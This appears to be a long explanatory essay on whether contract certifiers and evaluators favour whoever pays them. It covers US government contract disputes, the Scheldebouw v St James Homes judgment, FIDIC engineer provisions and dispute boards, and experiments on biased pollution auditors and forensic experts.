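The cases themselves were slow. The officer in Moorman ordered the taxiway in June 1942, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal to pay extra in January 1950. A defender of finality could fairly reply that the firm sued only because the Court of Claims kept encouraging contractors to sue, and that a rule without exceptions would have discouraged it.

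That reply has some force against the compromise of 1954, under which a contractor could spend years pursuing a dispute inside a department and then more years arguing about whether the department's decision was arbitrary. In *Simmons Company v. United States* (1969), a commissioner of the Court of Claims compared one such case to the wanderings of Odysseus and recalled that the Supreme Court had called the history of an earlier case "delay at its worst".

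The 1978 Act addressed delay more directly. For a claim of $50,000 or less, a contractor could demand a decision within 60 days. For a larger claim, the officer had 60 days to decide or to set a date for the decision. If the officer missed the deadline, the claim was treated as refused, and the contractor could go to a board or a court. Interest on any money due ran from the day the officer received the claim, which made stalling less attractive to the government.

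The other main argument is freedom of contract. Minton said nobody had forced the dam builders to sign. That was true, but Harlan had doubted whether the government would have agreed to any contract that did not let one of its officers fix distances.

The government was one of the parties, and Congress was limiting what it could ask for, so it is also odd to describe the reforms simply as interference with the parties' freedom. The reforms did take away a contractor's ability to make a binding promise not to sue in return for a better price, even if the contractor would gladly do so. This loss seems small compared with the power that officers had in 1951, especially as a contractor who is happy with the officer's decision can choose not to challenge it.

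Douglas also argued that review would make officials more careful, because they would have to answer for their decisions. If he was right, review helps even contractors who never appeal, because an officer cannot tell in advance which contractors will.

Congress kept the fraud-only rule in one place, a quick procedure that the 1978 Act created for disputes of $10,000 or less. A single board member could decide the dispute, within 120 days if possible, and neither side could overturn the decision except for fraud. Only the contractor could choose this procedure, and could do so after seeing the officer's decision. Moorman, by contrast, had to agree before any dispute arose that the department ordering the work would have the final say.

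## A buyer that appointed itself certifier: Scheldebouw v St James Homes (2006)

In the summer of 2005 the developer St James Homes was building flats at Grosvenor Waterside in central London. It used construction management, in which the buyer contracts separately with each specialist firm, without a main contractor, and hires a construction manager to coordinate them. The construction manager was Mace. Scheldebouw, a Dutch firm, was designing and installing the cladding on three of the buildings.

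Mace was also the main certifier under Scheldebouw's contracts. It certified the monthly payments, decided when the work was complete and granted extra time. On 26 August, St James told Scheldebouw that Mace was leaving by agreement and that St James would take over its role. Scheldebouw objected. St James replied that its reasons were irrelevant, that a construction manager acted entirely as the buyer's agent, and that neither Mace nor St James had any duty to be impartial.

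Scheldebouw sued in November, claiming that St James had broken the contracts seriously enough for Scheldebouw to end them. Jackson, the judge, first had to decide whether St James could take over as certifier. The dispute was about who would make the decisions from then on, so Scheldebouw did not have to prove that any certificate was wrong. Nothing in the judgment suggests that St James was planning to cheat.

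### The case for letting St James certify

The contracts named Mace as construction manager, but a list of definitions ended with a power to notify Scheldebouw of "any further or other person". Scheldebouw argued that those words covered only the design team, the last entry in the list. Jackson disagreed, partly because it would make no commercial sense if St James could replace its architect and engineers at will but not its construction manager. St James could therefore replace Mace, and it argued that "any other person" included St James itself.

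Earlier cases also seemed to support St James. Courts had accepted Dr Telfer, a shipowning company's president, as the certifier of repairs to its ship. In *Perini* (1969), an Australian case about the construction of a mail exchange, the certifier was the government's director of works. The judge held that the director remained a government employee but had to act fairly towards both sides when he certified. If a company's president or a salaried official can put the employer's interests aside, it isn't obvious why the employer can't do the same.

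St James also argued that Scheldebouw would still be well protected. St James's letter had denied that a construction manager had to be impartial, but at the hearing its barrister conceded the point and said this duty was enough protection. The architect still had to sign every certificate, and a cost consultant had to sign the ones for payment. If St James got a decision wrong, Scheldebouw could go to an adjudicator or to court.

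Scheldebouw replied that its contracts treated the buyer and the construction manager as separate throughout. The manager had to issue certificates to the buyer, so St James would be sending certificates to itself. Either side could challenge the manager's decisions, but St James would never want to challenge its own. Because challenges were slow and expensive, contractors in practice accepted most decisions, even when they had a good case.

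### What a certifier owes the contractor

Jackson reviewed about sixty years of cases and drew three propositions from them about anyone who makes such decisions under a building contract:

- The terms of the contract determine the decision-maker's precise role and duties.
- The decision-maker is generally not independent of the buyer.
- When deciding, the decision-maker must nevertheless act in a way that judges have variously called independent, impartial, fair and honest.

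He thought these four words overlapped but did not mean quite the same thing. In practice, a certifier must use professional skill and best efforts to reach the right decision, rather than one that favours the buyer. St James had therefore been wrong in September about Mace's duties.

*Sutcliffe v Thackrah* (1974) is one of the main authorities for the duty of fairness. The House of Lords held that architects could be liable to their client for a careless certificate. The client had hired them to design a house and supervise its construction, at a price of £22,368. In June 1964 he turned the builders off the site. The architects knew that some of the work was defective but failed to tell the colleague who was valuing it, so two certificates included payment for defective work. The client had to pay, and he couldn't recover the money because the builders went into liquidation. The architects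 accepted that they owed him £2,000 if they were liable.

The architects argued that they had to act fairly between the client and the builders, which made them rather like arbitrators, who can't be sued for negligence. Lord Reid considered this illogical, because judges aren't the only people who have to be fair. An arbitrator decides between the evidence and arguments of two sides, whereas an architect inspects the work, usually before there is any dispute.

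This liability gives a certifier who worries about being sued a reason to certify low, even without pressure from the buyer. The client can sue a certifier who carelessly certifies too much, but the contractor usually can't sue one who certifies too little. Mondaq's *contract administrators the obligation of impartiality and liability for incorrect certification* describes cases in Hong Kong and Australia in which contractors tried to sue architects for unfair certificates and the courts found that the architects owed them no duty of care. In the Australian case, the buyer had gone into liquidation, so the architect was the only defendant left.

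The duty of fairness also has limits. Estates Gazette's *AMEC Civil Engineering Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport* summarises a 2005 appeal about defects in a motorway viaduct. The government blamed the contractor and asked the project's engineer for a decision, which the contract required before arbitration. The engineer, who also faced a possible claim over the defects, found against the contractor. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision. The engineer had to act fairly but, like other certifiers, did not have to hold a hearing.

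The result was less harsh than it may seem, because the engineer's decision mainly allowed the government to start an arbitration when the time limit for doing so was about to run out. Somebody else would consider the defects again in that arbitration. But one of the appeal judges said, in a passage that Jackson quotes, that "independence" and "impartiality" must have a more restricted meaning for such an engineer than they have elsewhere.

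This informality gives another reason for refusing St James, though Jackson did not put it this way. In a 1971 case that he quotes, the judge excused architects from holding hearings because the parties' proper safeguard was the architect's "position of independence and skill". A buyer that certified for itself could still decide without a hearing, but it would lack the independent position that justified excusing certifiers from holding one.

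### Why it is harder for an organisation

Jackson decided that St James could not appoint itself, and gave nine reasons. One was that such an unusual arrangement needs an express term, and the general words about "any other person" were not enough. St James had already conceded that those words could not mean just anyone, because a construction manager had to be competent.

Jackson gave another reason in answering the argument from Dr Telfer and the director of works. He rejected Scheldebouw's claim that a buyer is incapable of certifying fairly, but he thought it harder for a buyer than for a professional firm the buyer hires, and harder for an organisation than for one of its own employees. A senior professional can conscientiously put the employer's interests aside, but it is more difficult for "the organisation itself" to decide against its own.

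He did not explain at length why this should be so, but an example shows how it might happen. Suppose a buyer's site engineer thinks a contractor deserves six more weeks, which will cost the buyer £150,000. If she is the certifier, she grants the six weeks and the matter is settled for the time being. If the buyer is the certifier, her opinion is only a recommendation. The project director may ask her to look at the dates again, and the finance director may ask why the company should volunteer to give up £150,000. If each of them merely wonders whether four weeks might be defensible, the company could end up granting four weeks without anyone lying, thinking the contractor is wrong, or deciding that four is the right number.

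St James could have tried to solve this by giving the job to one of its professional staff, but Jackson pointed out that the company would still have to adopt the employee's decision as its own. The useful distinction is therefore whether a named person's decision takes effect by itself or needs approval from somebody responsible for the budget, rather than simply whether the certifier is a person or an organisation.

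This part of the judgment rests on a judge's experience, not measurement. *Perini* establishes what the law expects of an official who certifies, not how often officials meet that expectation. Some organisations also have good reasons to be fair, such as needing the same cladding firms for their next development. Jackson's view still seems plausible, because an organisation has all the reasons its employees have to favour it, and usually lacks an individual professional's fear of personal disgrace.

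St James also argued that it had no conflict of interest. Lord Morris had said in *Sutcliffe* that an architect's duty to act fairly is part of looking after the owner, and St James said that both sides want certificates to be correct. Jackson agreed "in one sense". But he had seen many cases in which both buyers and contractors followed their commercial interests, and he remarked that property developers do not always welcome large awards to a contractor, however well deserved.

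### Two protections instead of one

Under most standard building contracts, Jackson said, two things make a contractor less likely to get too little. The certifier is an identified professional who is separate from the buyer, though paid by it, and has a duty to be fair. Tim Elliott, a barrister writing about the case in the magazine Building, called this "dual protection". If the buyer becomes the certifier, only the duty to be fair remains.

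Separating the certifier from the buyer is useful even when the certifier has a duty to be fair, because the duty helps only if the certifier obeys it or the contractor can show that they did not. A separate certifier is more likely to decide fairly because they don't have to pay the sums they certify. Similarly, most tenants would rather have damage assessed by a clerk the landlord pays than by the landlord, even though both have the same duty to assess it fairly.

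The other professionals' signatures were a poor substitute for an independent certifier. A certificate was valid only if everyone required to sign it did so, which meant each extra person could block a certificate but could not force one through. If the architect and the cost consultant thought £200,000 was due and St James thought £150,000, the two professionals could refuse to sign for £150,000, but then Scheldebouw would have no certificate. An arrangement like this protects a buyer against overpayment much better than it protects a contractor against underpayment.

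The manager could decide alone whether to grant extra time. It had to consult the architect but could ignore the advice. This gave it a lot of power, because a contractor who is refused extra time may have to pay damages for lateness and may also lose its claim for the costs of the delay.

St James's interpretation would also have let it dismiss the architect and the cost consultant and do their jobs itself. When Jackson raised this, St James's barrister called it "the Armageddon scenario". Jackson thought the description appropriate, because the contract would then be nothing like the one Scheldebouw had priced.

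But separation alone offers fairly little protection. Jackson had just held that St James could replace its construction manager, and the contract did not require St James to give reasons. His decision did not prevent St James from replacing a generous firm with a competent but stingier one.

An outside firm may also have its own money at stake. Eight months earlier, in *Costain Limited v Bechtel Limited*, Jackson had considered the role of the project manager for the rebuilding of St Pancras station, a consortium of engineering firms led by Bechtel. Bechtel stood to gain or lose money depending on the project's final cost. In April 2005 one of its executives called a meeting of staff, including people who worked on certifying the contractors' costs. One person there remembered him saying that they were to "aggressively disallow costs where we could". Bechtel did not dispute that he had told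 staff to act for the buyer rather than impartially, but argued that this was their job. Jackson found no evidence that he had told them to refuse money they knew was due, but thought the contractors had a properly arguable case that the manager had to be impartial.

### When a challenge is not worth making

St James could still argue that Scheldebouw's right to challenge decisions would correct any unfairness. That right had been less secure for some years after the Court of Appeal decided in *Crouch* (1984) that courts could not revise an architect's certificates where the contract gave that power to an arbitrator. CMS Law-Now's *Arbitration* (1998) describes how the builders Gilbert-Ash, in a dispute in Northern Ireland with the developer Beaufort, argued that this would put them at a "grave disadvantage" in court. In 1998, all five judges in the House of Lords agreed to overrule *Crouch*,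 as Francis (1998) reports in *Beaufort Developments (NI) Limited v Gilbert Ash NI Limited*.

Lord Hoffmann, one of the five, described certificates as having "provisional validity", meaning that they settle what is due unless somebody challenges them. He expected most to go unchallenged, so it is very important who the certifier is, because most of the certifier's decisions will in practice be final.

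Suppose, using invented figures, that a contractor has a 75 per cent chance of winning a challenge to a certificate, and that the challenge would cost it £60,000 on average after any legal costs it recovers. The challenge is worth making only if the shortfall is more than £80,000, since three quarters of £80,000 is £60,000. If the certificate is £70,000 too low, the expected gain is only £52,500, so the contractor should accept it even though its complaint is probably right. With a 50 per cent chance of winning, it should accept any shortfall up to £120,000.

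This matters much more if the errors all go the same way. Suppose a certifier makes ten decisions on a job and gets each one wrong by £40,000. If a separate certifier errs upwards about as often as downwards, the errors roughly cancel out and neither side loses much by accepting them. If the buyer is the certifier and errs downwards every time, the contractor loses £400,000 through shortfalls that were each too small to contest.

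The contractor might instead challenge all the valuations together. One challenge to the whole £400,000 would have an expected gain of £300,000, so it would be worth making even if it cost several times as much as a single dispute. Scheldebouw could have done something like this, since its contracts gave it ten working days after the final certificate to contest the total. But it would have had to do without the money until then, and to argue about ten separate valuations, some of them for work finished long before. The right to challenge therefore protects a contractor fairly well against a few large errors, but it does little against a long run of small ones unless the contractor can wait for the money.

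In the St Pancras case, Bechtel had gone further than St James and argued that a project manager didn't need to be impartial at all, because any adjudicator would be. Jackson replied that this would probably lead to a series of expensive adjudications, which made no commercial sense. Yet he refused to order Bechtel to certify impartially, partly because the contractors had agreed to adjudication, however slow and costly. These two views are consistent, because a judge can read a contract as requiring a fair certifier without being willing to supervise the certifying week by week.

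### When the contract names the buyer

A buyer can still become its own certifier if the contract clearly provides for it. In *Balfour Beatty Civil Engineering Ltd v Docklands Light Railway Ltd* (1996, Building Law Reports), the contract replaced the usual engineer with the buyer's own representative and had no arbitration clause. The Court of Appeal held that courts had no general power to revise the representative's decisions. Scheldebouw's barrister described this as the only recent reported case of a buyer acting as certifier, and said the judges clearly had misgivings but enforced what the parties had agreed.

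Two years later, in Beaufort's case, the House of Lords disapproved of the ruling about the courts' powers, as Francis notes. A buyer could still certify for itself if the contract said so, but a court could normally correct its decisions. Before then, contractors in Balfour Beatty's position had almost no way to challenge them.

The contractor's knowledge also mattered. Jackson had found no case in which a contractor had to accept the buyer's employee as certifier without having known or agreed to it. Mackay makes the same distinction for NEC4, a widely used British standard contract. A buyer may name its own employee as project manager when the parties sign, because the contractor then implicitly agrees. But the buyer needs an express term to switch from an outside firm to an employee halfway through, as a court held in a dispute between the chemicals company ICI and a pipework contractor,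 Merit Merrell.

The ICI dispute shows what Scheldebouw might have feared. In October 2014 the outside project manager resigned after ICI's parent company told him that its own staff had to approve any change to his valuations. The parent company's man took over, and the judge found that he decided to pay the contractor nothing more and looked for reasons afterwards. ICI argued, as St James had, that the contractor could go to an adjudicator. The judge answered that adjudication exists for disputes, and that the identity of the certifier is central to the ordinary running of the contract.

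## The engineer in international construction contracts: impartial, fair, neutral

FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, publishes standard construction contracts for use in any country. The best known, the Red Book, is for works that the buyer designs. It first appeared in 1957 and was based on the standard English civil engineering contract. Nisja, in *The Engineer in International Construction*, describes the typical Red Book project as infrastructure in Africa, South America or Asia.

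FIDIC adopted the engineer's double role as the buyer's agent and certifier along with the English wording. Consulting engineers earn fees from this role, so FIDIC, which represents them, has its own reason to keep it. But FIDIC has rewritten the engineer's duty twice since the 1980s and has given both sides an outside panel that can overrule the engineer during the work.

### From "impartially" to "fair"

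The 1987 fourth edition of the Red Book required the engineer to act "impartially" when making decisions that could affect either side's rights, according to a comparison of the editions by Lee and Zhang of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. English courts expect much the same of a certifier anyway. But in civil-law countries, where legal codes matter more than past judgments, people often asked how someone paid by one side could be impartial, according to *The Employer's Agent*, a commentary by the law firm Howard Kennedy.

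Before revising the form, FIDIC and a federation of European contractors commissioned a survey of its users. *EIC/FIDIC Questionnaire Survey* (Hughes, 1996) reports 204 replies from 38 countries, half from contractors and a third from consultants, the group that usually supplies the engineer. Of the consultants, 82 per cent said engineers are usually impartial, while 68 per cent of contractors said they rarely are.

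Each group's interests may not fully explain this. In response to another question, even among consultants, 54 per cent said engineers typically favour the buyer, and only 5 per cent said they favour the contractor. Perhaps many consultants thought that engineers get most decisions right but lean towards the buyer in close cases.

The sample was not random. Trade associations passed the questionnaires on, nobody knows how many people received one, and 37 replies came from Malaysia alone. Hughes and Shinoda (1999), in *Achieving satisfactory contractual terms for the engineer's role*, tested whether individual countries had distorted the results and found that respondents' views depended much more on their side of the contract than on their legal system. Consultants differed significantly from contractors on five of the seven questions about engineers and disputes, and from buyers on none.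 With only 26 buyers, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference, but the similarity between consultants and buyers is still awkward because consultants are supposed to stand between buyers and contractors.

In its 1999 edition, FIDIC stopped describing the engineer as an intermediary and said the engineer "shall be deemed to act for the Employer", meaning the buyer. But when the two sides could not agree on a claim, the engineer still had to make a "fair determination". FIDIC's guide, which Howard Kennedy quotes, said that the engineer was not a "wholly impartial intermediary" unless the parties added wording to make the engineer one.

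Howard Kennedy argues that "fair" still meant impartial. If a determination were simply the buyer's position, the engineer would have no reason to consult the contractor first, and it would be odd for the contract to let the buyer dispute it. This seems right, but the same form let the buyer list powers that the engineer could use only with the buyer's approval. If the list included extensions of time, an engineer who thought a contractor deserved 30 days would need approval to grant them and could not honestly grant fewer. The firm reports that in practice the engineer tends to do nothing and the claim goes to a dispute board.

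Ndekugri, Smith and Hughes (2007), in *The engineer under FDIC's conditions of contract for construction*, studied the 1999 form using case law, expert commentaries and two workshops with international participants from several professions. They identified three major changes:

- a duty to determine certain matters fairly had replaced the duty of impartiality
- the buyer could take more control of the engineer
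- either side could take disputes to a board

They concluded that the engineer's double role had not entirely disappeared, but that the form could accommodate parties who wanted the engineer to be only the buyer's agent. Their method was suited to finding out what the wording allowed, but it could not show whether engineers decided claims differently after 1999.

### An outside panel

A dispute board usually has one or three members, all independent of both sides. A standing board is appointed early and visits the site during the work, while an ad hoc board is appointed only after a dispute arises.

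Glover (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Dispute Boards*, traces dispute boards to the second bore of the Eisenhower Tunnel in Colorado, which went out to bid in 1975. Claims on the first bore had cost the state's highway department about $50 million. The board on the second bore had nothing to resolve for over two years, and there were only four minor claims in all. The board may deserve much of the credit, but crews digging a second tunnel beside the first also know far more about the rock.

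FIDIC offered dispute boards as an amendment to the Red Book in 1996 and made them standard in 1999. The buyer and contractor usually help to choose the members, sometimes through an outside institution. They normally split the fees equally, so the members depend on both parties for their pay rather than on one.

### A late drawing under the 2017 form

In 2017 FIDIC changed the wording again, so that the engineer must now "act neutrally" when helping the parties to agree on a claim or when deciding it, and is not deemed to act for the buyer while doing so. Fenwick Elliott's *The Role of the Engineer in the FIDIC 2017 Editions* explains that the drafters chose "neutrally" to avoid the trouble that "impartially" and "independently" had caused in civil-law countries. In its guidance, FIDIC says that acting neutrally means treating both parties "even-handedly", which is hard to distinguish from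 treating them impartially. Lee and Zhang think the engineer's role has returned to where it started.

The form also allows the engineer to make a determination without the buyer's consent. This probably matters more than the new adverb, because the buyer can no longer block a decision by withholding consent.

Suppose the engineer issues the drawings for a bridge's foundations six weeks late. The contractor gives notice in time and claims 40 extra days and $600,000. Howard Kennedy's *FIDIC 2017 Books* sets out the time limits up to the point where the claim reaches the board:

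1. The engineer consults both sides and has 42 days to get them to agree. The buyer offers ten days and no money, and the contractor refuses.
2. The engineer has another 42 days to make a determination, and grants 15 days and $200,000. Both sides must comply with this unless it is later revised, so the buyer owes the $200,000 now.
3. Either side has 28 days to send a notice of dissatisfaction with its reasons. If neither does, the determination becomes final. The contractor sends one.
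4. The contractor has 42 days from its notice to take the dispute to the board, or the notice lapses and the determination becomes final after all. The board awards 35 days and $500,000. The buyer must pay the extra $300,000 even if it plans to contest the decision.
5. The buyer can give its own notice of dissatisfaction and go to arbitration. If the arbitrators agree with the engineer's original figure, the contractor has to give back the $300,000.

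If everyone uses the full time allowed, the dispute reaches the board after 154 days. A King's College London study, *2024 Dispute Boards International Survey* (Nazzini and Macedo Moreira, 2024), found that a board's process commonly takes 76 to 90 days. The contractor would therefore wait about eight months for the extra $300,000. This is slow, but the 1999 form set no time limit on the engineer's determination.

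The deadlines don't affect both sides equally. Under the form, a claim counts as rejected if the engineer fails to decide it in time. This lets the contractor move on to the next stage, but it also lets an engineer favour the buyer by doing nothing. A contractor who misses the deadline for a notice of dissatisfaction is bound by the engineer's figure, however low.

The duty to be neutral also does not apply when the engineer issues a payment certificate. Fenwick Elliott point out that a contractor who challenges a certificate may eventually get a determination, to which the duty does apply.

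### How often the parties accept a board's decision

Glover reports a 2018 study of 231 projects with boards, nearly all of them on FIDIC forms. The parties complied immediately with 66 per cent of the boards' 512 decisions. They took 32 decisions to arbitration, and arbitrators overturned seven of them.

Glover calls this powerful evidence and says that only 1.4 per cent of all decisions were overturned. He was president of the foundation that ran the study, and the foundation exists to promote dispute boards. Arbitration overturned 22 per cent of the decisions that reached it, though losing parties presumably took their strongest cases there. After at least 28 per cent of the decisions, the parties neither complied immediately nor went to arbitration. Some of them may have paid late or settled, and some winners may have given up.

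The King's College survey is larger and also favourable. Its 213 respondents reported about 4,000 boards, although some may have reported the same board. Most said court or arbitration proceedings followed no more than a tenth of the time. When they did, the later decision was rarely or never substantially different.

Boards don't seem to side automatically with buyers. Glover reports that boards for California's transport department made recommendations on 1,182 issues, favouring the contractor on 48 per cent, the department on 37 per cent and neither side outright on the rest. Contractors had little reason to bring claims they expected to lose, so these figures don't show that the department's own decisions were usually wrong. The department accepted 57 per cent of the recommendations that went against it, while contractors accepted 44 per cent of those that went against them.

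Those rates are a reason to prefer binding decisions, but in the King's College survey, Nazzini and Macedo Moreira found that parties complied with binding decisions and nonbinding recommendations at similar rates. Their figures rest on respondents' general impressions, so California's count of actual responses seems more reliable, at least for California.

Suspicion of bias also persisted. In the King's College survey, 83 per cent of individuals who worked with boards said they had very rarely suspected a chair of bias, but only 48 per cent of companies and other organisations said the same. The usual reason for suspicion was a member's relationship with the other side. The individuals included board members, so this looks a little like the 1996 survey, in which the people who did the judging rated it more highly than many of the people they judged.

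### Can an engineer be neutral towards the client?

Contractors raised this doubt again at FIDIC's users' conference in London in December 2025. BCLP's *FIDIC Contracts* (2026), a law firm's account of the event, reports their concern that people tend to favour whoever pays them, even unintentionally. Delegates also discussed engineers who judge faults in their own designs, though some thought the designer often understands such faults best.

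In *The Elephant in the Room*, Lumbwe, an adjudicator and arbitrator, makes a stronger case against the engineer's role. He cites several surveys of what causes construction disputes. In one, poor contract administration and late, incomplete or incorrect designs all ranked near the top. Engineers are often responsible for these failures, so they often judge claims they helped to cause, as in the example of the late drawings. He acknowledges that the surveys do not estimate the cost of these failures, and that "contract interpretation issues", another leading cause, can be anyone's fault. He also argues that a later appeal to a board does not remove the conflict of interest in the first decision.

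He is right that the conflict remains, but an appeal can limit the harm to the contractor. In practice, the choice is between demanding better conduct from an engineer who depends on the buyer and making it easier to have someone else check the result.

Requiring neutrality takes almost no effort and covers every determination, including the many that nobody will challenge. An honest engineer can also cite the requirement when the client complains. But the Red Book already required impartiality at the time of the 1996 survey, and most contractors still said engineers were rarely impartial. The question was about construction contracts in general, so it doesn't directly test FIDIC's wording, but the result gives little reason to expect much from the word "neutrally" while the buyer still chooses and pays the engineer. FIDIC now addresses the problem largely through training, including a workshop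 on the skills engineers need to determine matters "in a neutral way". Training should help engineers who misunderstand the role, but it won't do much for those who understand it and are worried about their next commission.

A board seems the better remedy, because its members don't owe their position to one side. It is also fairly cheap. Glover puts the direct cost at 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the contract price, so on a $50 million project the contractor's half would be $12,500 to $125,000. Standing boards often receive a monthly fee whether or not there is a dispute, so part of the cost of a challenge has already been paid. This makes small shortfalls more worth contesting than if each one needed a new adjudicator, though the contractor still has to spend time preparing its case.

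The main weakness of boards is that the parties can leave them out. Glover cites a 2024 study of 454 projects in 74 countries, which found that the board clause was the part of the FIDIC contract most often deleted or amended. In the King's College survey, 26 per cent of companies and other organisations had discussed having a board and decided against it, mainly because of the cost. Without a board, a contractor may have to wait for arbitration before anyone independent reviews the engineer's figure.

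FIDIC is considering another revision, but it can't stop a buyer from crossing out a clause. The banks that lend to these projects have more power to insist on a board. In the King's College survey, all the funders who answered the question about policy said they had one of including boards in at least some projects. But only five funders took part, and most of them had also discussed a board for a project and then left it out.

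## Two experiments on whether evaluators favour whoever hires them

Two experiments published in 2013 measured whether evaluators favour whoever hires them, one with pollution auditors in India and the other with American psychologists and psychiatrists who advise courts. Court cases can't show how often a certifier's dependence on one side distorts findings, because a dispute reaches court only if somebody notices a shortfall and can afford to sue. Surveys like the one FIDIC helped commission in the 1990s record only opinions. To measure bias, a researcher needs either a correct answer to compare with the evaluator's finding, or two groups of similar evaluators who judge the same thing and differ only in who hired them.

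### Readings just under the limit

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. This arrangement, known as auditee-pays, is also an issue in the auditing of AI companies. The auditors visited three times a year, sampled the wastewater and boiler gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

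The system had safeguards against the conflict of interest. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulators, auditors and plants they talked to before their trial all agreed that the audits were unreliable. A plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, an auditor could hardly have taken all the samples.

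The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 for new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average.
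- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year only, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

To calculate the accuracy payment, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely they varied. If the auditor reported 90, the back-checker found 190 and the standard deviation was 200, the score was −0.5. They then averaged the scores across pollutants. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

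Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules. The auditors there did not know they might be checked, and the results affected nobody's pay. For particulates (fine particles in the boiler gases), the auditors reported 7 per cent of readings above the legal limit, while the back-checkers found 59 per cent above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks.

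Across all the pollutants at these plants, 56 per cent of back-checks met the limit, but the auditors reported a figure about 29 percentage points higher. At plants under the new rules, this gap shrank to about 5 points, so false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Duflo and colleagues compared the gaps, rather than just the auditors' reports, because the plants' actual pollution might have changed during the trial.

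The 29-point gap is not a precise estimate for the whole state, because the researchers favoured old-rules plants whose auditors also worked under the new rules so that they could compare the same firm under both systems. The same audit firms reported a reading as compliant 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the scheme. The same firms' readings were also closer to the back-checks under the new rules, but that comparison used far fewer readings and the difference could have been due to chance.

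Pollution also fell at plants under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and there was no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The researchers thought those readings were genuine, partly because the plants had poor records.

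The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power if it was slightly over the limit, so a plant that was 20 per cent over had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator made such threats more than 70 per cent of the time when a reading exceeded ten times the limit.

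### Which change made the difference?

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package because the researchers had too few plants to test each part separately, but they have some evidence about two of the parts. Reported pollution at these plants had fallen during the first year, but jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the accuracy payments began. That suggests the payments made auditors more truthful, although something else may have changed at the same time, and no plants stayed under the new rules without the payments for comparison.

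The evidence on back-checks is weaker. Late in the trial, auditors who had recently been back-checked tended to file more accurate reports on plants under the old rules. Perhaps they had realised that someone might check their work there too.

The trial doesn't isolate the effect of random assignment or of payment from a central fund, the two changes that made auditors independent of the plants. The other two changes made inaccurate reports easier to detect or more expensive. The trial is therefore good evidence for independence combined with checking, but much weaker evidence for independence alone.

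Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional checks. An assigned auditor whose work nobody checks can take both the fee and a bribe. This argument seems right, but it rests on economic reasoning, not on the trial's results.

The higher fee alone probably did not produce honest reports. The researchers estimate that taking proper samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than the usual practice, while the average payment rose by only 21,000. An auditor who cared only about this year's profit would have made more money by keeping the increase and inventing the readings. The researchers also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

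Credit ratings provide evidence on whether it matters who pays an evaluator, because the company that issues a bond often pays for its own rating. In a 2011 study that Duflo and colleagues cite, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake, as one would expect if payment influences judgement. The agencies were not assigned at random, however, so other differences between them may explain some of this.

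### The same files, scored for different sides

Many American states can keep sex offenders in custody after their prison sentences end if a court considers them too dangerous to release. Each side may hire an expert to assess the offender. Earlier research in Texas had found that the prosecution's experts gave higher risk scores than the defence's, but lawyers may have hired experts who already agreed with them.

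To rule this out, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, assigned each expert to a side. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard risk assessments in return for later paid work. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 118 signed up and 108 came back about three weeks later to score files, for $100 each. A lawyer spent about 15 minutes telling each expert about a large case. He told half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. There was no case, and all the experts got the same files about real offenders.

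The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) leaves more room for judgement than the Static-99R. It produces a score from 0 to 40 and requires the evaluator to judge traits such as superficial charm. The Static-99R relies more on facts in the record, such as the offender's age and previous convictions.

On the three main files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference between the two groups' averages in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations (d = 0.85). With a difference that size, if both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no bias.

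The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a court might. In 29 per cent of the pairs, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher, according to Pacific Standard. Boccaccini said normal variation should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3 per cent of pairs. Such a gap could matter because 30 is a common threshold for concern.

However, the comparison with 3 per cent probably exaggerates the effect of changing sides. If a three-point difference is at most 0.85 standard deviations, the standard deviation within each group was at least about 3.5 points. On the same bell-curve assumption, one expert would outscore another on the same side by more than six points at least 11 per cent of the time. So some of the very large gaps came from ordinary disagreement between experts, though the bias still made them much more common.

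The effect was weaker on the Static-99R. RSOL Wisconsin's blog post *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013) says the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four files. It also says the researchers discarded data from four participants who guessed that the case was fake.

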